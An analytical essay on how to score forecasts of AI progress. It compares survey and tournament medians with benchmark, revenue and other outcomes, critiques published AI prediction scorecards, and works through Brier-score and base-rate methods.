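On AI benchmarks, outcomes have usually beaten the median forecast. On questions about computing power, research papers and public opinion, they have often fallen short of it, and in a large early set of AI questions, about as many outcomes beat the median as fell short. The 70% base rate in the ten-call example is therefore realistic for some question pools but not for others.

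### Metaculus questions from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with outcomes due between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the crowd had leaned to one side:

1. For each question, take the crowd's final forecast and find the probability it gave to values below the actual outcome. Anything above 50% means that the outcome beat the median.
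2. Reverse the result if a lower number meant faster progress.
3. Test whether the results are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as they should be if the crowd had no bias.

Across all the questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread. With 69 questions, the test would have detected one if more than about 66% of outcomes had fallen on the same side of the median, so the base rate was between about 34% and 66%.

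The errors balanced out because AI did better on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than it expected. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, but the difference could be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that all the slower measures are relevant to AI. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference dates. A scorer who wants a base rate for AI capabilities could reasonably leave these questions out, which would raise the rate. The results are also old, since most outcomes came before GPT-4 or very soon after it.

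When the crowd expected too much, it was often far off. The outcome was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, the second range would contain four times as many outcomes as the first.

Two other sets of Metaculus questions show no sign that the crowd underestimated AI progress overall. Prieto found no bias in an earlier series of 34 resolved questions, and in the 2021 count described in the previous section, the crowd leaned slightly towards overestimating progress. Metaculus also reported in 2023 that its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no AI questions, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But a crowd can beat that baseline and still underestimate progress on one type of question.

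### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

The clearest evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

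| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Every probability is below 50%, so all four outcomes showed faster progress than both groups expected. An unbiased forecaster's probabilities would average about 50%. If the four results were independent, an unbiased forecaster would have an average as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time, and one as low as the experts' about 4% of the time.

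However, the olympiad result should not count fully. The question asked what year AI would win a gold medal, so it had resolved by 2025 only because the medal came early. Without it, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, and the probabilities of averages that low rise to about 0.8% and 12%. Even these probabilities are too low, because the same improvement in language models raised all three benchmark scores. The case against the superforecasters is fairly strong, but the experts may have been unlucky.

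*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews another experiment with similar results, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the result was far into the upper tail of their forecasts. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. A "faster" call was therefore easier to get right against Hypermind's median than against Metaculus's.

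Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

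Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, "no change" would have been a poor forecast, so we can learn little about AI from that rule's good overall record.

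### Direction and margin in the 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey of 421 people, introduced in the first section, allows a more complete count because its numerical questions all had the same deadline, the end of 2025. The table uses figures from Epoch AI. The last column divides the actual change since the survey's starting value by the change the median forecaster expected.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Side of median | Actual change as share of expected |
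|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | Above | 102% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Above | 106% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Above | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Above | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | Below | 78% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Above | 227% |
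| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | Below | 15% |

Four of the five benchmark results beat the median forecast, a base rate of 80%. Across all seven questions, five results beat it. That rate of 71% is close to the 70% in the ten-call example, though its 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 92%.

The average benchmark gained only 19% more than forecasters expected, a smaller miss than the base rate of 80% suggests. On FrontierMath, the margin was 0.7 percentage points, or a handful of problems out of several hundred. If a scorer treated FrontierMath and RE-Bench as ties, two benchmarks would be above the median and one below.

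The two narrow results also depend on how the scores were measured, and both margins could have been larger under other rules. The RE-Bench outcome is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Epoch AI's own tests determined the FrontierMath outcome, and they often give lower scores than the developers' tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's test but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's.

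AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how its own staff did in the survey. Relative to other participants, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted more progress than there was. But the outcome was still above the median forecast of 1.1, so both would have been right if scored only on direction.

A little over a third of participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the outcome on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Although most participants gave no ranges, these results suggest that the main forecasting failure was on revenue and that the 80% base rate on benchmarks overstates how wrong people were.

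An outdated starting value explains part of the revenue error. The survey used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, while the companies' revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the rises were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three would happen, so the result is only weak evidence that respondents expected too little progress. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve.

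The participants were unusual in that most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A survey of the general public would probably have produced lower forecasts, and therefore a higher base rate of outcomes that beat the forecast.

### Forecasts for 2026 that AI has already passed

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025 and which Todd joined that August. Todd discusses five of the panel's questions.

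| Question | What most of the panel expected | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Less than Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Less than Todd's 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
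| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five outcomes are ahead of the forecasts, but this does not mean the base rate is 100%. Four of the five questions run to the end of 2026, so the count may have surprisingly-early bias. The size of the lead on FrontierMath is better evidence. Todd expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, and it got close to that more than three years early.

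Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but the outcomes for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still above Todd's ranges. The other three outcomes were within range or on course to be. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. If the panel had agreed with Todd on revenue, "slower" might have been the correct forecast.

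Forecasts about mathematics show how far off experts can be. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems, around 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the median expert was right that this was more likely than not by 2040, but probably expected it many years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

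### Are forecasters generally too slow about AI?

Todd's explanation of the errors suggests that they could affect many kinds of AI forecast. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also forgot that steady progress tends to multiply a low benchmark score, not add to it. If one step takes a model from 2% to 4%, an equivalent step from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Forecasters who add a fixed amount for each step will underestimate anything that grows exponentially, including revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

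The evidence for a general bias is mixed. The Metaculus crowd overestimated computing power and paper counts, and the 2025 survey overestimated public concern. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that the economic transformation many of them also predicted has not arrived.

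AI has beaten expectations on revenue as well as on benchmarks. Revenue, which measures what customers will pay, exceeded the forecasts in both the 2025 survey and the panel. The share of work done with AI's help did too, by a smaller margin. The most defensible conclusion is that forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and how much AI companies earn, but not AI's effects on the wider economy. The error was larger among superforecasters and the public than among AI experts.

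This greatly changes the no-skill rate. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey together contain eight benchmark outcomes, excluding the olympiad, and seven of them beat the median. The table shows what a forecaster with no skill would score in different pools by saying "faster" nine times and "slower" once, as the ten-call forecaster did.

| Question pool | Outcomes above the median | No-skill rate |
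|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, all types | Between 34% and 66% | 37% to 63% |
| AI Digest survey, all seven questions | 71% | 67% |
| Benchmarks in the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey | 88% | 80% |

Eight correct calls out of ten would be impressive in the first pool, but a forecaster with no skill should expect that record in the last. The 88% comes from seven out of eight, which has a Wilson interval of 53% to 98%, and the interval should be even wider because the scores tended to rise together.

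### What happens when the consensus adjusts

A base rate depends on the particular set of forecasts as well as the outcomes, so it can change even if AI keeps progressing at the same pace. If the consensus is too low by half a standard deviation, "faster" is right 69% of the time. If forecasters notice and raise their forecasts by three quarters of a standard deviation, the consensus becomes too high by a quarter of a standard deviation, and "faster" is right only 40% of the time.

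OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the 2025 survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts, and Epoch AI found that their median was too high. Whether AI beat the consensus on FrontierMath therefore depends on which group's forecasts the scorer uses.

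| Forecasts for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | Median | Side on which the outcome (40.7%) fell |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants before o3 | Under 24% | Above |
| Survey participants after o3 | About 10% too high | Below |
| All survey participants | 40% | Above |
| Metaculus, 15 forecasters | 65.7% | Below |
| Metaculus, 22 forecasters | 42.4% | Below |

The last two rows come from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) and a later version of that estimate. A forecaster who expected 41% could have correctly answered "higher" against the overall survey median and "lower" against either Metaculus estimate. The survey median was nearly perfect partly because it combined a group whose forecasts were too low with one whose forecasts were too high. About a third of the participants had answered before o3.

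Some groups adjust their forecasts faster than others. In Steinhardt's experiment, machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted since then. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the size of AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

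On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts expected more from AI. The median superforecaster thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Forecasting faster progress than the superforecaster median may therefore be harder to get right than the superforecasters' old record suggests, but forecasting faster progress than the public's median may still be easy.

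Forecasters can raise their forecasts and still underestimate AI progress. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published the result that exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

A median also hides disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. Those forecasters already expected faster progress than the median. If their forecasts prove accurate and others start to copy them, the median will rise and a call of "faster than the median" will become harder to get right.

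Prediction market prices adjust continuously, so they may be less prone to lasting bias. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that events happened about as often as their prices implied. This result does not rule out a bias in prices on AI benchmarks, because a pool that is well calibrated overall can contain errors that cancel out, as the Metaculus tournament did.

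High benchmark scores also limit how far results can exceed forecasts. FrontierMath is at 94%, so no future score can beat a forecast by more than six points, and a score on SWE-bench Verified could beat the 88% that forecasters expected in 2025 by at most 12 points. New benchmarks start with low scores, which leave more room for surprises, so a base rate from new benchmarks may not apply to old ones.

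The next good test is the AI Digest survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, 2026. Before forecasting, participants could read how the 2025 forecasts had turned out, including the large error on revenue. If most outcomes beat the median again, forecasters will have failed to correct a bias they knew about. If outcomes split evenly around the median, anyone who kept saying "faster" because it worked in 2025 will have a hit rate of about 50%.

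## What do published scorecards of AI predictions show?

A survey records what a group of people expected, so anyone can later check whether the outcome fell above or below the median. Most published scorecards instead cover a single author or team. They list what was predicted and what happened, but rarely what anyone else expected at the time.

### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its authors grade them as hits, partials or misses. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions graded since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Of the ten from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses.

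The hit rate depends on what a partial is worth.

| Credit for a partial | Ten predictions from 2025 | 59 predictions from 2018–2024 | All 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 53% | 48% |
| Half | 45% | 59% | 57% |
| Full | 70% | 66% | 67% |

2025 was the worst year in the series if only full hits count, but it was slightly better than the average of the earlier years if partial hits count as full hits.

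State of AI Report (2026) defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Some partials were near misses. In 2019, for example, the authors predicted that a Google breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning, and they later counted about four. But they also gave half credit to predictions that were still pending. In 2023, they predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election. They graded this a partial and explained, "Not yet, but there's still time."

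Half credit also rewards compound predictions. One prediction made in 2025 was that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against such laws but the court had not ruled on it, so the prediction earned half a point. Suppose a forecaster combines an event that has a 90% chance with an unrelated event that has a 10% chance. Both happen 9% of the time and exactly one happens 82% of the time, so the expected credit is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.50. The less likely event alone would have an expected credit of 0.10.

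Some of the full hits look generous too.

| Prediction graded as a hit | Evidence the authors cited |
|---|---|
| A small image-recognition model matches the best score, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters | A model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters |
| An AI-generated song enters the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | One song "already did this", and another reached number 27 in Germany |
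| AI agents built on transformers surpass human performance in rich game environments | Two systems "make progress in this direction" |
| A large AI company acquires or builds a company that makes inference chips | Reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was raising money, and that cloud companies were designing their own chips |

The authors added "or builds" to the last prediction in the edition where they graded it, although their rule is never to edit the original wording. A stricter grader who counted all four of these predictions as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 42%, or from 57% to 51% with half credit for partials. The authors are strict about deadlines, however. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They graded this a miss a year later, although chips were central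 to American export controls by 2022.

Whether the State of AI Report's 48% hit rate (33 of 69 predictions) is good depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. If a well-informed outsider had given each prediction a 30% chance, we would expect about 21 hits, and 33 would be excellent. If the outsider had given each a 50% chance, 33 would be slightly below expectation. The State of AI Report argues, fairly, that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, but this argument doesn't provide a better benchmark.

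The predictions also vary in difficulty. At least four of the hits were predictions that little would change, including one that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. The leader drove 1.45 million. The authors don't give their own probabilities either, so readers can't tell whether the authors expected two hits out of ten or seven.

Readers can vote on the nine predictions due in 2027, and State of AI Report calls the result a live crowd forecast. This forecast could serve as a consensus if the site saved the votes from a fixed early date, though the prediction may sway people who read it before voting. One of the nine reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, so voters may be answering different questions.

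### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. For 15 quantitative predictions, it compared how fast each quantity moved with how fast the scenario predicted it would move. The overall result was about 65% of the predicted pace.

Unlike a hit rate, this method measures the size of each error. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

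The overall figure depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Across individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, the AI Futures Project preferred to combine results by category, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%.

The graders also had to decide which forecast to grade. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error. A scorer who wants to judge the forecast readers saw should use the curve from the original graph.

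There was no agreed measurement of "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, so the team graded against its own estimates. It had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that uplift scored only 17% mostly because of this revision, not because it had grown slowly.

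AI Futures Project judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace but gave no count. It conceded that one long passage had already been true when the scenario came out. It also judged that AI's ability to help make bioweapons was on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader objected in the comments that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for the higher level.

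Later in 2026, the team graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was poor, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

Progress can be slower than a scenario predicted and still faster than the consensus. Suppose a benchmark score starts at 40%, the consensus forecast is a rise to 50%, the scenario's forecast is a rise to 60%, and the actual result is 53%. Progress was 65% as fast as in the scenario, but a forecast of "faster than the consensus" was correct.

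The 2025 AI Digest survey provides a real consensus for a few predictions. AI 2027 predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company alone, more than the survey's median for three companies combined. The implied call of "higher" was right, although the scenario appeared after the survey, when newer figures were available. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which suggested a year-end score above the survey's median. That call would have been wrong.

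AI 2027 has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, one of the scenario's most important dates. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, had a median of 2032 for the same milestone. Even Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median of 2030, so the scenario's date should not count as his forecast.

### A tracker that never marks a prediction wrong

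*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the same scenario. AI agents gather the evidence, now every week, and the site's owner, who has no affiliation with the scenario's authors, approves each change of status. In spring 2026 the counts were:

| Confirmed | Ahead | On track | Behind | Emerging | Not yet testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 9 |

The owner reports that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. The share is 26% if only confirmed predictions count, and 87% if "emerging" and "not yet testable" ones are left out of the total.

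None of the tracker's six categories means "wrong". A prediction that comes true early moves to "confirmed" at once, while one that misses its date can stay "behind" indefinitely. The tracker therefore can't produce a hit rate, and its count of successes is open to surprisingly-early bias. It also isn't fully independent, because its owner uses AI Futures Project's grading as one reference point.

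In the tracker, most of the capability predictions were running behind schedule, but several about security were ahead of it, a difference that a single percentage would hide. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario.

Outside graders have to use judgment even when a prediction contains a number. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reviewed the scenario after six months and treated two versions of the OSWorld benchmark as interchangeable. No AI system passed the score predicted for August until October 3. A grader could reasonably call this a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

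### Four verdicts on "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and an AI arms race between America and China. In March 2026, Claude graded the essay's main claims for *How did Leo do?* (2026), and Google's model Gemini criticised the result twice, while a person supplied the prompts and worked on the presentation. *How did Leo do?* rated as the clearest miss a forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, because the highest figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader replied that it was not yet April, so the forecast's deadline had not passed.

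Another reader built a scorecard for the essay's two-year anniversary. It counts three predictions as on track (capabilities, the pace of scaling, and investment), one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. The prediction marked wrong is that open-source models would fade. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. If the essay meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, that prediction has been right so far.

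A third scorecard, the AI Prophecy Index (2025), marks the revenue forecast as confirmed. Its AI-assisted assessment adds up the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, more than $270 billion a year, which is poor evidence for the forecast because much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so the forecast came true roughly on time if companies' revenues may be combined.

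The graders also chose different predictions. The anniversary scorecard covers eight, and the AI Prophecy Index tracks 22 by Aschenbrenner. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or had evidence in their favour, but most of the political ones had not. For example, the leading AI companies had not merged into a government project, and America had loosened its export controls. One of the successes on Dubach's list is the chipmaker AMD's forecast of the AI chip market, which Aschenbrenner had only cited.

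Dubach thinks several of the predictions were months ahead of the consensus, but that readers of industry analysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of them. Dubach made this judgement two years later, and testing it would require other people's forecasts from June 2024.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* took September 2025 as the deadline and graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the deadline.

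| What the forecast might mean | Grade |
|---|---|
| 90% of all code by September 2025 | Wrong |
| 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025 | Depends on the company's figure for that month |
| 90% of Anthropic's code, with no deadline | Right by September 2026 |
| 90% of programmers' work | Unknown, because a share of code does not measure this |

The last distinction matters because AI has greatly increased the amount of code. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, their handwritten code would be only about 2% of the total. AI could therefore write 90% of the code without replacing any of the code engineers used to write.

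Comparing the forecast with a consensus could give yet another grade. If a March 2025 survey had put the median date for AI to write 90% of Anthropic's code at 2028, a call of "sooner" based on Amodei's forecast would have been right.

Amodei's forecast is one of 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded. Of the 12, one was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. This is consistent with the surveys in which forecasters expected too little because, as Taylor points out, people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Only one of the 12 predictions included a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

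### Self-grading and grading by language models

Authors who grade their own predictions know what they meant, which helps when the wording is unclear but also lets them choose the kindest reading. They don't always choose it. AI Futures Project preferred the averaging method that gave the lower pace, and Taylor marked one of her own predictions false. The State of AI Report advises readers to treat its "partial" grades "with appropriate suspicion" because its authors grade themselves.

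Grading by language models requires a clear rule as much as grading by people does, even though the models have no reputation to protect. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three AI assistants to grade his own predictions. ChatGPT and Claude both gave 8 out of 10 to the prediction that Google would lead in AI video and virtual worlds. The prompt didn't define an 8, and two models that rely on the same news can easily agree on a vague grade.

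A reader of AI Futures Project had GPT-5.4 Pro regrade AI 2027 in March 2026. The model estimated progress at 70% of the predicted pace (range 60% to 80%), partly using evidence from after the original grading's cutoff at the end of 2025. It described the figure as an inference from mixed evidence and gave no formula, so another grader couldn't repeat the calculation. Models are more useful for finding evidence, as they do for the AI 2027 tracker, or for applying a written rule to a long list of predictions.

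### What the scorecards would need

The scorecards hold authors accountable for what they said, while most commentators never check their own predictions. The State of AI Report lets anyone download the wording, grade and available reasons for every prediction, so readers can find the predictions that were generously graded as correct. But without a consensus to compare against, nobody can calculate a base rate or no-skill rate for these records, which we could do for the ten-call example.

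| Record | Consensus or baseline available | What a scorer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | None for the 69 graded predictions | Probabilities from the authors and from outsiders, saved at publication |
| AI Futures Project | The 2025 survey for a few quantities, and FutureSearch's date | Outside forecasts for the other quantities, and a fixed list of predictions |
| *AI 2027 Tracker* | None | A deadline for each prediction, a "wrong" category and outside forecasts from April 2025 |
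| Scorecards of "Situational Awareness" | None from the time of the essay | A list of predictions chosen without regard to outcomes, and other people's forecasts from June 2024 |
| Amodei's code forecast | None | A definition of "the code", and a survey on the same question from March 2025 |

Scorers can still recover some old baselines from market prices. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that the market value of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, would reach $500 billion within a year. It was about $165 billion when the authors graded the prediction. The prices of ASML share options in 2021 would give a rough estimate of how likely investors thought the rise was. Most of the other predictions had no such market, and if scorers asked people today what they would have expected then, hindsight would bias the answers.

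## How should calls of this kind be scored?

Most of what a bare hit rate leaves out is easy to record when the forecaster makes the call and hard to recover later. A scorer who starts early enough can follow these steps:

1. Define the question pool, for example every benchmark in a named survey.
2. Write down how the forecaster produces the signal and how large a divergence triggers a call.
3. Set each question's deadline, the source that will settle it and the treatment of ties.
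4. Save the consensus, with the date and time, whenever the forecaster decides whether to make a call.
5. Record every decision, including "no call".
6. Attach a probability to each call.
7. After the deadlines, score the forecaster, the consensus and a simple baseline on the same questions.
8. Publish the table of calls and outcomes, the coverage, and an interval for the difference in scores.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) applies a similar discipline to alarms that an AI model in training is about to gain an ability. The researchers choose their thresholds on one set of training runs, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of the runs in which the ability never appears. They then freeze and time-stamp every setting and score fresh runs once. If the ability appears without an alarm, that counts as a miss. Their grading rule took some trial and error. They first tried defining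 success as a fraction of each run's own best score, which failed twice, and now use a fixed score. (Even a run that learns nothing reaches 90% of its own best.)

Software can handle the time stamps. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public test in which AI forecasters first submit a cryptographic fingerprint of their probabilities, which commits them to the numbers. They reveal the numbers after the deadline, when the system also saves the price on the prediction market Polymarket. A forecaster's score is the market's Brier score minus their own. If the price was 60%, the forecast was 80% and the event happened, the forecaster scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Copying the price scores zero. Nobody can delete a bad forecast, but anyone can register, so a developer could still enter many forecasters and advertise the best.

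If no consensus has been published, the scorer may be able to build one. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts that other people made just before it.

The baseline should be stronger than pure chance. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, tried a simple rule: after an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predict another at least as large within 50 kilometres and 21 days. The rule correctly predicted only about 5% of such earthquakes, but its p-value against randomly shuffled earthquake times was below 0.001 because earthquakes cluster. Luen and Stark recommend testing forecasters against rules like this one. For AI progress, the equivalent rules are always predicting "faster" and extrapolating the trend.

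### The ten-call example with probabilities

Suppose the forecaster had given each of the ten calls a 70% chance of being right. A hit then costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a miss costs 0.7² = 0.49, so the Brier score is

(8 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.17

A coin, which always gives 50%, scores 0.25. So does the consensus if it is a median. The constant rule gives "faster" a 70% chance every time. Nine of the ten outcomes were faster, so it scores

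(9 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.13

The forecaster scores better than the coin but worse than the constant base-rate rule. The forecaster and the rule gave identical probabilities on nine questions and differed only on the "slower" call, where the forecaster's penalty was 0.49 and the rule's was 0.09. One call can't prove that the forecaster is worse than the rule, but the record contains no evidence that they are better.

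The result also depends on the base rate and on how uncalled questions are treated. In the last column below, the forecaster's probability is 50% for each question they didn't call, since a reader would have only the consensus to rely on.

| Forecast | Brier score, ten called questions | Brier score, all 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coin or median consensus | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The forecaster | 0.17 | 0.23 |
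| Always 60% "faster" | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Always 70% "faster" | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Always 80% "faster" | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With a base rate of 60%, estimated from earlier questions, the forecaster would be slightly ahead on the ten called questions but behind on the full pool. Metaculus similarly gives forecasters zero for a tournament question they don't answer, on a scale where zero is the average score of everyone who answered it.

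Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split a forecaster's lead over the consensus into calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and resolution, which is how well the forecaster separates questions with different outcomes. On the ten called questions, the forecaster leads the consensus by 0.080. Calibration accounts for 0.079 of that lead, because the forecaster leaned towards "faster", and resolution accounts for 0.001.

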